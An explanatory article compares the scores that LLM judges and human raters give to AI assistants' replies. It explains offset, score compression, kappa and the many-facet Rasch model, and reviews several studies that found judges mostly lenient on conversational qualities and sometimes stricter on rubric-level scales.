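# Leniency and strictness of LLM judges compared with human raters in free-text feedback on AI assistants

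## What does it mean for an LLM judge to be lenient or strict?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to comment on, score or compare the outputs of other systems, here mostly replies from AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Human raters, who may be users, paid annotators or experts in the subject, used to do this job. An LLM judge and a human rater often give the same reply different comments and scores, and for a given judge the difference is often in the same direction. A judge is lenient if it gives higher scores than people do for the same work, and strict if it gives lower ones.

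In an invented example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and whether it is safe to reheat. The assistant replies that rice keeps for a week, that one reheating is fine if the rice gets steaming hot, and that glass containers are better than plastic. A paid annotator gives the reply 2 out of 5 and writes: "A week is too long for rice, people get ill from that. Didn't ask about containers." An LLM judge gives it 4 and writes: "The response is clear, well organized and addresses both parts of the question. The storage tips add value. It could also mention cooling the rice quickly." The annotator points out an error, while the judge gives general praise and a suggestion. This one reply doesn't show that the judge is lenient, because leniency is a tendency across many replies.

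LLM judges took over much of this work because people are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made an early case for them in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Open-ended questions have no single right answer, so a simple program cannot mark them, and the older automatic metrics, which count words shared with a reference answer, work badly. An LLM judge is cheap to run at scale and gives reasons for its verdicts. To check those verdicts, they collected six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and asked 58 human raters to vote on pairs of answers. Most of the raters were graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert in 85% of votes, while two human experts agreed with each other in 81%.

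That result was striking in 2023, but it cannot show whether GPT-4 was lenient, because the votes are comparisons and a judge that marks every answer two points too high still picks the same winner. GPT-4 also graded single answers in the study, but Zheng and colleagues converted those grades into preferences before computing agreement, which removed any constant leniency from them too.

### Offset, compression and agreement

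Severity is a rater's tendency to score low or high on work of the same quality, and both people and models have it. The simplest estimate of a judge's severity is the offset, which is the average difference between the judge's score and the human score on each item. A positive offset means the judge scores higher than the humans and is therefore more lenient. The offset is only meaningful if the judge and the humans used the same rubric, with the same written criteria and score levels.

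A judge can have an offset of zero and still show score compression, which means it uses only a narrow part of the scale and gives better and worse replies nearly the same score. If that part is in the middle of the scale, the judge is lenient toward bad replies and strict toward good ones, and the two errors cancel in the average.

Studies of LLM judges often report neither number. The usual practice, as Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, complains, is to ask only how well the judge agrees with people. Researchers have several ways to measure that. Correlation (usually Pearson's r) captures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the human ones. Exact agreement is the share of items on which the two scores are identical. Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for luck:

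kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. The quadratic-weighted form of kappa suits ordered scales because it weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The table gives all of these measures for three invented judges. The last judge scores nine replies that the human rater scored 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9.

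| Human scores | Judge scores | Offset | Correlation | Exact agreement | Kappa | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | +1 | 1.00 | 0% | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 33% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 to 9 | 2 to 10 | +1 | 1.00 | 0% | −0.11 | 0.93 |

The judge in the top row scores every reply one point higher than the human does, yet its scores correlate perfectly with the human scores. Adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so even a perfect correlation can't rule out an offset. The bottom row is arguably more misleading, because 0.93 looks like near-perfect agreement on weighted kappa, a measure that is meant to penalize offsets. Weighted kappa compares the actual squared gaps between the two sets of scores with the squared gaps expected by chance. When replies vary a lot in quality, the chance gaps are so large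 that a constant one-point error barely lowers kappa.

Exact agreement has a different weakness, which is that it can be high by chance when one label dominates. If two judges each label a random 95% of replies safe, they will agree on about 90% of all replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports this kind of inflated agreement among safety judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that each one's exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa, which corrects for chance. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement.

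Correlation and agreement can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same judge. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 LLM judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of them also passed a test that compared their kappa with the kappa between humans. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects correlations with experts from 13 studies, ranging from 0.40 to 0.94, and warns against reading them as agreement. Kappa doesn't show whether a judge is strict or lenient, since either can lower it. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend publishing the confusion matrix, a table of how often each human label was paired with each judge label, alongside any single coefficient. An offset is easy to see in this table because the disagreements fall mostly on one side of the diagonal. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the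 table also gives the true positive rate, which is the share of acceptable replies that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate, which is the share of faulty replies that it rejects.

### High agreement beside different scores

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, studied the problem on a task where people hardly disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven LLM judges and two text-matching rules marked each answer correct or incorrect against a list of reference answers. In a preliminary check, three human raters matched their own majority vote about 98.5% of the time, so there was a firm human score to compare with. Even judges with more than 90% agreement could land over 10 points away from the human score, according to the study. (For any one set of yes-or-no verdicts the gap cannot exceed the share of disagreements, so the two figures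 presumably cover different sets: agreement averaged over all nine models, and the gap for a single one.)

In the study's full list of scores, the human raters marked 70% of answers correct, averaged over the nine models. The judge Llama-3 8B marked 83% correct, an offset of +13 points, and gave every model a higher score than the humans did. Its percent agreement with the humans was still well over 80%. GPT-4 Turbo was about one point stricter than the humans.

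Judges whose scores were far from the humans' could still rank the models in nearly the same order. One of the text-matching rules, which accepts an answer only if it contains a reference answer word for word, was 15 points stricter than the humans, yet its rank correlation with them across the nine models was 0.99. Mistral 7B was 10 points too lenient and had a rank correlation of 0.98. Thakur and colleagues compare a consistently harsh judge to a very strict teacher, who gives everyone lower marks but keeps the students in the same order. A judge with a consistent offset can be good enough for picking the best of nine models, but not for measuring what share of answers is right.

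Thakur and colleagues preferred Scott's pi to Cohen's kappa because of how each calculates chance agreement. Kappa uses each rater's own distribution of scores, which reduces the penalty for a difference in their averages, the difference that a comparison of severity should detect. Pi uses the raters' pooled distribution instead.

They also estimated a "leniency bias", the probability that a judge answers "correct" when it is not tracking the truth. Most estimates were well above 0.5, and they interpreted this as a tendency toward leniency. That seems a little hasty, because about 70% of the answers were correct. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was 0.69, so its guesses would leave the average score about the same, which is consistent with an offset close to zero. By the same arithmetic, Llama-3 70B's estimate of 0.90 implies an offset of two to three points toward leniency, which matches its actual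 offset.

Unlike trivia questions, most work given to LLM judges has no right answer. Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, so the judges look nearly interchangeable on that measure, but they differed in severity by up to 219 points. The study used essays rather than assistant replies, but the statistics work the same way for both.

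### The many-facet Rasch model

An offset is a difference between averages, and it misleads when raters have seen different replies. Whoever happened to get the worst batch looks strict. Educational testing has worked on this for decades, and its standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted to the scores that human raters and 17 LLM judges gave to news summaries. The model concerns one small decision at a time, whether a rater gives score k or the score just below it:

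log [ P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ] = item quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold k

Item quality is how good the reply is on the raters' shared scale. Rater severity lowers the odds of the higher score by the same factor on every item. Criterion difficulty accounts for how a high score may be harder to get on one criterion, such as relevance, than on another, such as fluency. Each step on the scale has its own threshold, since moving from 4 to 5 may be harder than moving from 2 to 3. All four terms are in logits, the unit of log-odds, so one can add and subtract them.

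Suppose a reply has quality 1.0, the criterion has difficulty 0, and the step from 3 to 4 has threshold 0.5. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are 0.5, so a rater choosing between those two scores gives the 4 about 62% of the time. For a rater of severity 1 scoring the same reply, the log-odds are −0.5 and the share drops to about 38%.

If every judge scores every item, the basic model ranks the judges in the same order as their raw averages, so it adds little. It is more useful when the data are incomplete, because it can compare raters who scored different replies, as long as their assignments overlap enough to link them. It also handles the ends of the scale better. If people already give a reply 5 out of 5, a lenient judge can't score it any higher, so a raw offset shrinks simply because the replies are good. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) explain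 in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that a version with separate thresholds for each rater can also detect compression.

A single severity figure per judge is an average, so it can hide variation across questions and texts. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the model to nine LLMs that rated social media comments for hate speech, and added a term for each pairing of an LLM with one of the ten survey questions. In 30 of the 90 pairings, the LLM's severity on that question differed significantly from its overall level. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared an LLM judge with human graders on 45 solutions and found that the judge gave less credit than people did for wording close to the reference solution. But compression would produce the same pattern, because the human graders gave such solutions higher grades.

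Severities also need a common zero point to be compared, and whether low severity amounts to leniency depends on what a high score means. Cong and colleagues fitted the model to humans and LLMs separately, which suits their purpose but puts the two sets of severities on separate scales. Sachdeva and Boudol instead fixed the scale from human ratings and then placed the LLMs on it, so their figures can be compared. All nine LLMs had lower severity than the median human rater. In the Rasch sense, a severe rater is one who is reluctant to give high scores. Because a high score on Sachdeva and Boudol's scale means a more hateful comment, a rater with low severity is quick to flag comments, which a user whose comment was flagged would call strict.

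### Which humans?

People differ in severity too, even after training. In *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a Council of Europe handbook chapter, the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes describes two trained raters who marked the same 21 essays by learners of German. Their marks correlated at 0.66, but they gave the same level to only 24% of the essays, and in all 16 disagreements the same rater was more generous. Eckes adds that high agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because two equally lenient raters will also agree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) goes further and treats disagreement between raters of different severity as expected, but its approach requires each rater to be consistent.

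Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found the same spread in ratings of AI output. They reanalyzed scores that 15 trained raters gave to summaries, most of them machine-written, on seven-point scales. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. Many summaries had scores from only one person. Adjusting for severity changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries.

The human score depends on who the raters were and how many there were. When a single annotator rates each reply, an offset compares the judge with that annotator's habits as much as with any human standard. Averaging over several raters reduces the influence of any one rater's habits. The kind of rater also matters. When Cong and colleagues compared seven of their larger LLM judges with a mixed panel of three experts and five crowd workers, the judges' and the panel's estimates of summary quality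 had a rank correlation of 0.41. When the same LLM scores were compared with those of the three experts alone, the correlation was 0.69.

Disagreement among human raters does not fully explain the differences in severity. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, two trained raters differed in severity by about 1% of the score range, while the LLM judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it. The human graders of the Brazilian essays are unknown. This does not affect the 219-point spread between judges, but any claim that a judge is stricter than people is only as reliable as those graders' scores.

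### Tone, faults and score

All of these measures deal with scores or verdicts, but a comment can also be lenient or strict in its tone and in how many problems it names, and neither determines the score. An LLM judge might list six small faults and give a 4, while an annotator writes one line about a serious error and gives a 2. The judge is stricter if we count faults, but the annotator is stricter if we compare scores. A count of faults also doesn't show whether they are real or whether the judge missed others. Precision measures the share of flagged problems that are real, and recall measures the share of real problems that the judge flags.

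In a sample judgment from the MT-Bench paper (Zheng et al.), GPT-4 compares two answers about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. The first answer just repeats itself. GPT-4 prefers the second, calls it relevant and accurate, and names no fault in it. But the second answer says that mortgage and credit card rates may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, and buying bonds normally pushes rates down. Few people would disagree with GPT-4's choice, so the judgment would count as a success in an agreement statistic despite the missed error.

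## When do LLM judges rate AI assistants more generously than people do?

In four studies from 2026, LLM judges and people rated the same texts on the same questions. The texts were assistants' replies in three of the studies. In all four, the judges gave higher scores than people did on most of what they rated, and the gap was widest on questions about how a conversation felt. The only judge with a published figure on whether the assistant had completed its task was slightly stricter than people.

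### How the conversation felt and whether it worked

Developers often test assistants on simulated users, which are language models that play the person in a conversation and may rate the assistant afterwards. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 American crowd workers on 165 customer-service tasks to find out whether the simulated users behave and rate as people do. The tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer of an airline or a shop contacts an assistant that can look up and change records but has to follow company policy. In one task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three people role-played the customer in each task, each in a separate conversation with the same assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2. They then answered eight multiple-choice questions, for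 example on whether the task succeeded, how efficient the assistant was and whether it felt human-like.

The models answered the same survey as people. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's answers with people's answers about the same conversations. GPT-5.1's overall agreement with people was near the average for the models. Its ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 on human-likeness and by 0.83 on willingness to use the assistant again, but lower by 0.15 on task success.

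These offsets are on scales of different lengths. The human-likeness question has three answers (no, partially and yes), so the largest possible gap is 2, and GPT-5.1's offset is 55% of that. Because the offset is more than half the scale, people's average must have been below "partially" and GPT-5.1's above it. The offset was 21% of the range on the reuse question, which has five answers, and 18%, or about 0.7 points, on the overall score from 1 to 5.

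The strictness on task success is much smaller, at about 4% of the range, and hard to interpret. One of the five possible answers is that company policy ruled out the request and the assistant explained this clearly, which isn't obviously better or worse than a partial success. The gap of 0.15 could depend on where that answer sits on the scale.

The analysis covers only the survey ratings, not the answers to the two open questions at the end of the survey, which asked what the assistant did well or badly and how it could improve. The people also took part in the conversations, while GPT-5.1 only read them. One person had to keep telling the assistant that it had the wrong reservation, which is more annoying to do than to read about. Some people also found the replies long-winded because the chat window displayed the assistant's intermediate steps. Part of the offset may therefore come from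 the difference between having a conversation and reading one. The study did not have other people rate the same transcripts, which would have separated this effect from the difference between human and LLM raters.

There is less evidence of leniency for the other 30 models. Zhou and colleagues published the absolute gap between each model's ratings and people's, which doesn't show whether the model rated too high or too low. For most models, the typical gap was about a quarter of the scale. On direction, they report only that other models generally followed GPT-5.1's pattern. Training a model to imitate users did not seem to bring its ratings closer to people's. The three models furthest from people's ratings were all among the four that developers had fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behavior.

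Simulated users also made the conversations easier for the assistant. They were politer than people, gave more information up front and pushed back less when the assistant made mistakes. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. A developer who uses the same model to simulate users and to rate the conversations therefore gets generous ratings of conversations that already went better than they would have with people.

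Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reported better results for simulated users in *SimulatorArena*, but they measured correlation. They collected 909 conversations in which crowd workers used nine assistants for math tutoring or for writing documents, and the workers rated each conversation from 1 to 10. Simulated users then had similar conversations, which GPT-4o rated. When the simulated users had detailed profiles of real people's habits, GPT-4o's average ratings for groups of conversations had a rank correlation with the workers' averages of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing. For single conversations, the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.33.

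The study reports no offset, and its method would have hidden one because Dou and colleagues standardized the human ratings before computing the correlations. They subtracted each rater's average and divided by the spread of that rater's scores, which removes differences in severity. They also published raw averages for people and for simulated users, and the same versions of six assistants appear in both lists. For the tutoring conversations, people gave these six an average of 7.2 and simulated users gave them 7.8. The averages were 8.1 and 8.4 for the writing conversations, and both were 8.0 for the finished documents.

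This is only a rough comparison, because the two lists come from different conversations, on different problems and topics. Averaged over the six assistants, real and simulated students both reached the right answer about 66% of the time. This doesn't suggest that the tutoring ratings were higher because the simulated students had an easier time, as in the customer-service study. GPT-4o was more generous than people about the interaction but about level with them on the product, which resembles the split in GPT-5.1's survey answers. Although the average ratings for documents were about level, the ratings for some assistants differed widely. Phi-3 Medium, the assistant whose documents people rated lowest, got 6.1 from people and 7.5 from GPT-4o.

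### Faults that the judges let through

In a study of health chatbots, LLM judges were more lenient than human raters even though the humans, like the judges, only read the replies. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which was designed with advice from five Indian health organizations. Fifteen data workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue and whether a woman who had a Caesarean six years ago can plan a normal delivery. Qwen3, Llama 3.1 405B and the Indian model Sarvam-M answered the questions.

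Twenty-three data workers, all native speakers but not medical experts, then rated the answers as yes, somewhat or no on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M judged the same answers on the same criteria. Both models gave scores close to the maximum, and the workers' averages were lower on all four criteria.

The judges' scores also barely varied. Their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was about 0.07, compared with 0.27 for people. If yes counts as 3, somewhat as 2 and no as 1, a judge that answers "yes" 24 times out of 25 and "somewhat" once has a coefficient of 0.07. This score compression is at the top of the scale, so it also produces leniency.

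The correlation between each judge's scores and the human raters' scores was only about 0.13. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score can't correlate strongly with anyone, so the compression probably explains some of this. It can't explain all of it, because the two judges' scores were both compressed and still had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other.

Hamna and colleagues report that people marked answers down heavily for missing information, factual errors (including subtle ones), and weaknesses in the particular language, while the judges tended to overlook these faults. This evidence bears more directly on comments than anything in the customer-service study, because the data workers recorded voice notes explaining their ratings and the judges wrote out their reasons. But the paper doesn't count how often each side named each fault, so it is unclear which faults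 contributed most to the gap.

The leniency barely changed the ranking of the three models. People and judges both gave Qwen3 the highest average score, Sarvam-M a slightly lower one, and Llama the lowest. When they compared answers in pairs, people still preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M preferred Qwen3's answers to its own, so favoritism toward its own writing probably doesn't explain its high scores.

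If a judge overlooks faults, its offset should be larger for worse answers. A small test of a university chatbot is consistent with this. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that uses policy documents to answer students' questions about postponing exams. Three human raters and GPT-5.4 scored its answers to 43 questions on groundedness (whether the documents support the answer) and correctness, each from 0 to 2. On groundedness, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.67 and the people 1.63, almost no offset. On correctness, the averages were 1.44 and 1.24, an offset of +0.20, or a tenth of the scale, even though the judge's prompt included three sample answers with their proper scores.

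Those answers came from a copy of the small model Llama 3.2 3B that stores its numbers at reduced precision to make it cheaper to run. Farinas and colleagues then had people score answers from the same model at full precision, run on a commercial hosting service. People's average score for correctness rose from 1.24 to 1.43, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 1.44 to 1.48, so its offset shrank to about +0.05. (GPT-5.4's second average covers three runs of the test, and people scored only one of them.) GPT-5.4 was lenient toward the worse set of answers but scored the better set almost the same as people did. A university that relied on its scores would have underestimated how much correctness it lost by running the cheaper copy.

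Other judges may not share this leniency toward weak answers. In the study's wider comparison, GPT-5.4 gave the weakest model, the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B, an average of 1.17 across groundedness and correctness. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave it 0.96 and Qwen3.5 gave it 0.83, although Gemini scored each of the six better models higher than GPT-5.4 did. People did not score the 1B model's answers, so it is unclear which judge would have been closest to human ratings.

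### Judges against a panel of experts

Crowd workers and data workers may miss things that a specialist would notice, so the gap might change when the raters are experts. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with 26 specialists from a large payment network. Five models each wrote an explanation, rather than a chat reply, of which kinds of merchant are risky for a payment company, ranging from grocery stores (low risk) to gambling and telemarketing (high risk). Each model then scored all five explanations ten times, and the specialists scored them with the same rubric on a ten-point scale.

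The judges' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts', and they were higher in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and text. The experts never saw the models' names. When Wang and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Expert 4" for the judges too, the judges' scores were still 0.43 points higher on average, so the judges were not simply deferring to well-known names.

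Some of the offset comes from models overrating their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 1.14 points higher than the experts did, and Grok 4 scored its own 1.03 points higher. Across the five models, the average offset for a judge's own text was +0.63. Excluding these five scores from the overall average leaves about +0.42, so the judges were also lenient toward other models' texts.

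GPT-5.1's offset of −0.01 covers only its score for its own explanation, so it doesn't show that the model is an exception. It gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet's explanation 9.02, compared with 8.88 from the experts. With Claude's name removed, it gave 8.90, almost the same as the experts' score.

The comments changed more than the scores, which differed by 0.12 points. When GPT-5.1 was given Claude's name, it called the text "one of the clearest rationales among all models". Without the name, it wrote that the explanations "occasionally lack the granular specificity" of the best ones.

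An offset of half a point is also smaller than the standard deviation of the experts' scores for the same text, which ranged from 0.67 to 0.88, so a judge half a point above the average would not stand out on the panel. The judges nearly always differed from the panel in the same direction, which is more unusual. The study used only five texts, all fairly good, so it can't show how the judges would have scored a bad one.

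### The offsets side by side

The table lists each offset with the people and LLM judges whose ratings produced it. The last column shows the offset divided by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

| Study | People | Judge | What they rated | Offset | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Crowd workers who had the conversation | GPT-5.1 | Human-likeness, 3 answers | +1.11 | 55% |
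| same | same | same | Willingness to reuse, 5 answers | +0.83 | 21% |
| same | same | same | Task success, 5 answers | −0.15 | −4% |
| Hamna and colleagues | 23 data workers, native speakers | GPT-4o, Sarvam-M | Four criteria, 3 answers each | Positive on all four | Not published |
| Wang and colleagues | 26 payment experts | Five models | Risk explanations, 10-point scale | +0.46 | 5% |
| Farinas and colleagues | Three raters, background not stated | GPT-5.4 | Correctness, 0–2 | +0.20 | 10% |
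| same | same | same | Groundedness, 0–2 | +0.04 | 2% |
| Dou and colleagues (different conversations) | Crowd workers who had the conversation | GPT-4o | Tutoring interaction, 1–10 | about +0.6 | 6% |
| same | same | same | Finished document, 1–10 | about 0 | 0% |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because a single step on a three-answer question is half the range. Still, the direction is nearly always the same, although the judges come from several companies and the people range from crowd workers to payment specialists. The type of rater doesn't obviously explain the size of the offset. The same crowd workers gave much lower ratings than GPT-5.1 on human-likeness and slightly higher ratings on task success.

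The quality being judged seems to matter more. For groundedness, GPT-5.4 could compare the answer with the policy passages in its prompt, and its offset was close to zero. A judge can also read a finished document directly. A transcript doesn't settle whether an assistant felt human or whether a customer would come back, and GPT-5.1 was furthest from people on those two questions. The health study fits this pattern less well, because the judges were also lenient about clarity, which a reader can see in the text. The languages may be part of the reason, since people penalized weaknesses in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam that the judges overlooked.

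### Are the people too harsh?

When LLM judges consistently give higher scores than people do, the difference alone doesn't show which scores are wrong. The judges' scores may be fair, and people may be too harsh or too inconsistent to serve as a standard.

Human raters disagree with each other. In 186 cases, two of Dou and colleagues' crowd workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, and their ratings differed in 78.5% of those cases. For tutoring, the ratings differed in 85.3% of 34 cases. Each worker had a separate conversation, though, so some ratings may have differed because one conversation was better.

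Zhou and colleagues report the opposite, with an agreement score of 97.4 out of 100 between groups of people and 72.1 for GPT-5.1. The 97.4 more likely compares group averages, in which individual differences cancel out, than individual answers. An average gap of 2.6 points between individuals would require people who had separate conversations to give identical answers about nine times out of ten, because each step on the survey's five-answer questions is worth 25 points and steps on questions with fewer answers are worth more.

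Inconsistency alone usually doesn't create an offset, because ratings that are too high cancel those that are too low. But at the top of a scale, raters can only err downward, so careless raters will look strict when the answers deserve a "yes". This could account for part of the gap in the health study, where the LLM judges rated nearly everything at the top. The data workers also said that accuracy was hard for them to rate, and no doctor checked their ratings, so they may have marked down some answers that were right. Rater error is a weaker explanation for the gap in clarity, because the workers were more confident about that criterion and a native speaker of Malayalam is a better authority than GPT-4o on whether a Malayalam answer reads well.

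In the university study, one of the three raters was stricter on correctness than the others, but GPT-5.4 was more generous than all three. Its average was 1.44, and theirs were 1.14, 1.28 and 1.30. The payment experts don't look harsh either, with an average of about 8.3 out of 10.

The crowd workers in the customer-service study could be generous too. τ-bench has an automatic check that passes a conversation only if the company's records end up exactly as they should. The workers counted 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successes, though the check has known faults, so some of these probably were successes. These workers are also less likely to have been careless, because the study kept only work that passed a screening by GPT-5. In a trial on 51 conversations, this rather strict screening rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted, so it may also have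 excluded some honest raters.

It isn't clear what being too harsh would mean for the largest offsets in the table, because they concern the user's own impression (whether the assistant feels human) and intentions (whether they would use it again). The participants were playing a role, so their answers may differ from those of customers with a real flight to change, but they were the ones who had talked to the assistant. GPT-5.1's answers to these questions are useful only as predictions of what people would answer, and its average on human-likeness was off by more than half the scale.

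## When are LLM judges stricter than people?

The judges in the previous section were mostly lenient, although GPT-5.1 rated task success slightly low in the customer-service study. Strict judges appear mainly in studies that ask judges to choose between written levels, such as "some errors" and "many errors". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the broadest of these studies, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They took human-rated texts from seven public benchmarks and had three LLM judges rate them again, one criterion at a time. They divided the resulting 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, such as an assistant's reply and its correctness, into nine panels.

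The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all among their makers' faster and cheaper models. Each explained its verdicts, but the offsets concern only the verdicts. The study's main purpose was to compare LLM judges with decision models, classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no comment. One decision model, Jev, also usually gave low scores, even though it works differently from the LLM judges and had different instructions.

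### Lower scores on six panels out of seven

On six of the seven panels whose criteria had three to five ordered levels, all three LLM judges rated the texts lower on average than the human raters did. The offsets in the table are in levels. The last column is the three judges' average offset divided by the distance between the lowest and highest level.

| Panel | Texts | Human raters | Levels | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Share of range |
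|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Essays by learners of English | 2 trained raters | 5 | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 | −27% |
| FED-Dialogue | Whole conversations | 5 crowd workers | 3 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.52 | −24% |
| USR-PC | Replies in small talk | 3 dialogue researchers | 3 | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.33 | −17% |
| FED-Turn | Single turns of conversations | 5 crowd workers | 3 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −9% |
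| HelpSteer2 | Assistants' replies | 3 annotators | 5 | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 | −9% |
| LFQA | Answers by ChatGPT and Reddit users | 3 crowd workers | 3–4 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.12 | about −5% |
| USR-TC | Replies in conversations about facts | 3 dialogue researchers | 3 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 | +5% |

Only the HelpSteer2 panel consists entirely of replies from AI assistants. The chatbots in the FED panels, Meena and Mitsuku, are older than ChatGPT, and in about a third of the FED conversations a person wrote the replies instead of a chatbot.

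Whether the judges were stricter than the raters didn't depend much on the setup. On six panels, all the judges still scored lower than the raters when they read a whole rubric at once, when they reasoned for longer, and when Rao and Callison-Burch switched to each company's more expensive model. Part of the ELLIPSE gap comes from rounding. The two raters' average often fell halfway between levels, and rounding these cases up raised the human scores by 0.23 levels. Compared with the unrounded averages, Luna still scored 1.04 levels lower, DeepSeek 0.93 and Gemini 0.54.

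### Yes-or-no checks on health replies

Luna was stricter than physicians on HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbot replies about health in which each criterion is either met or not met. One criterion, for example, is whether the reply is free of inaccuracies that could lead to harm. Between two and five physicians judged each of the 406 pairs, and they considered the criterion met in 53.7% of them. Luna considered it met in 39.9%, an offset of −13.8 percentage points. The other two judges were close to the physicians, with offsets of −1.5 points for DeepSeek and +0.2 for Gemini.

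Luna rejected 88 of the 218 pairs that the physicians had accepted, and accepted 32 of the 188 that they had rejected. Gemini disagreed with the physicians on 83 pairs, but it was too strict about as often as it was too lenient, so its errors canceled out in the offset.

This is the study's best evidence on assistants' replies, because physicians rather than crowd workers supplied the labels. One of the three judges was strict. On the same pairs, Jev was lenient by 6 points and Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, by 11. Results were also mixed on the other panel with yes-or-no criteria, where teaching assistants marked students' chemistry answers. Luna and DeepSeek were lenient by 2 and 4 points, and Gemini was strict by 7.

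### Conventions missing from the rubric

On the panels with ordered levels, the human raters had each benchmark's original instructions, while the LLM judges read versions that Rao and Callison-Burch had adapted. The two researchers suggest that the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention.

Grammar scores for the ELLIPSE essays are the clearest example of LLM judges being stricter than people. The rubric assigns level 2 for "many errors" and level 3 for "some errors", but doesn't define "many". The human raters had training in scoring essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, so they presumably knew what was normal for that group. The LLM judges had only the level descriptions and a note that level 5 means "native-like facility", a standard by which most learners' essays look poor. They scored grammar 0.99 to 1.95 levels lower than the human raters did,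 but cohesion only 0.52 to 0.62 levels lower. The cohesion descriptions include features a reader can point to, such as transitional words.

A similar convention could explain the depth scores in the FED conversations. The criterion is only that the system discusses topics in depth, so crowd workers may have considered whether a conversation was deep for a chatbot. Each LLM judge matched the human score in 4% of the conversations, while individual workers matched their colleagues' average in 58%.

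The two USR panels can be compared more directly because they use the same wording for the criterion of how engaging a reply is. On USR-PC, where 59% of the raters' scores were at the top level, the judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters. On USR-TC, where 35% were at the top level, the judges scored at most 0.31 levels below them. Rao and Callison-Burch think the raters compared each reply with the others in the same collection. But the description of the top level mentions "an interesting fact", and only USR-TC's replies are based on facts, so the judges may have found more to reward there.

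Rao and Callison-Burch tested how much of the disagreement came from the offsets by shifting the judges' recorded scores up or down by whole levels, without rerunning the judges. Raising every ELLIPSE score by one level increased exact agreement with the human scores from 14% to 47% for Luna and from 30% to 60% for Gemini. The two trained raters agreed with each other 51% of the time. The judges had therefore ranked the essays reasonably well but scored nearly all of them too low.

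After the shift, the judges still agreed with trained raters less than the raters agreed with each other, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.31 to 0.48 compared with 0.50. Adding a level to every score also can't undo score compression. More than a third of the human scores were in the top two levels, but before the shift no judge put more than about 4% of its scores there.

Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the exercise for 31 criteria across six panels. Before any shift, the judges' accuracy tended to be further below the raters' on criteria with larger offsets, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This relationship disappeared after they shifted each judge's scores by the best number of levels for each criterion. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because an offset automatically lowers exact agreement. On a three-level scale, raising every score by one level also comes close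 to giving every text the top score, which can improve a human rater's agreement too. On fluency, one of the FED criteria, it would raise the raters' own agreement from 71% to 87%.

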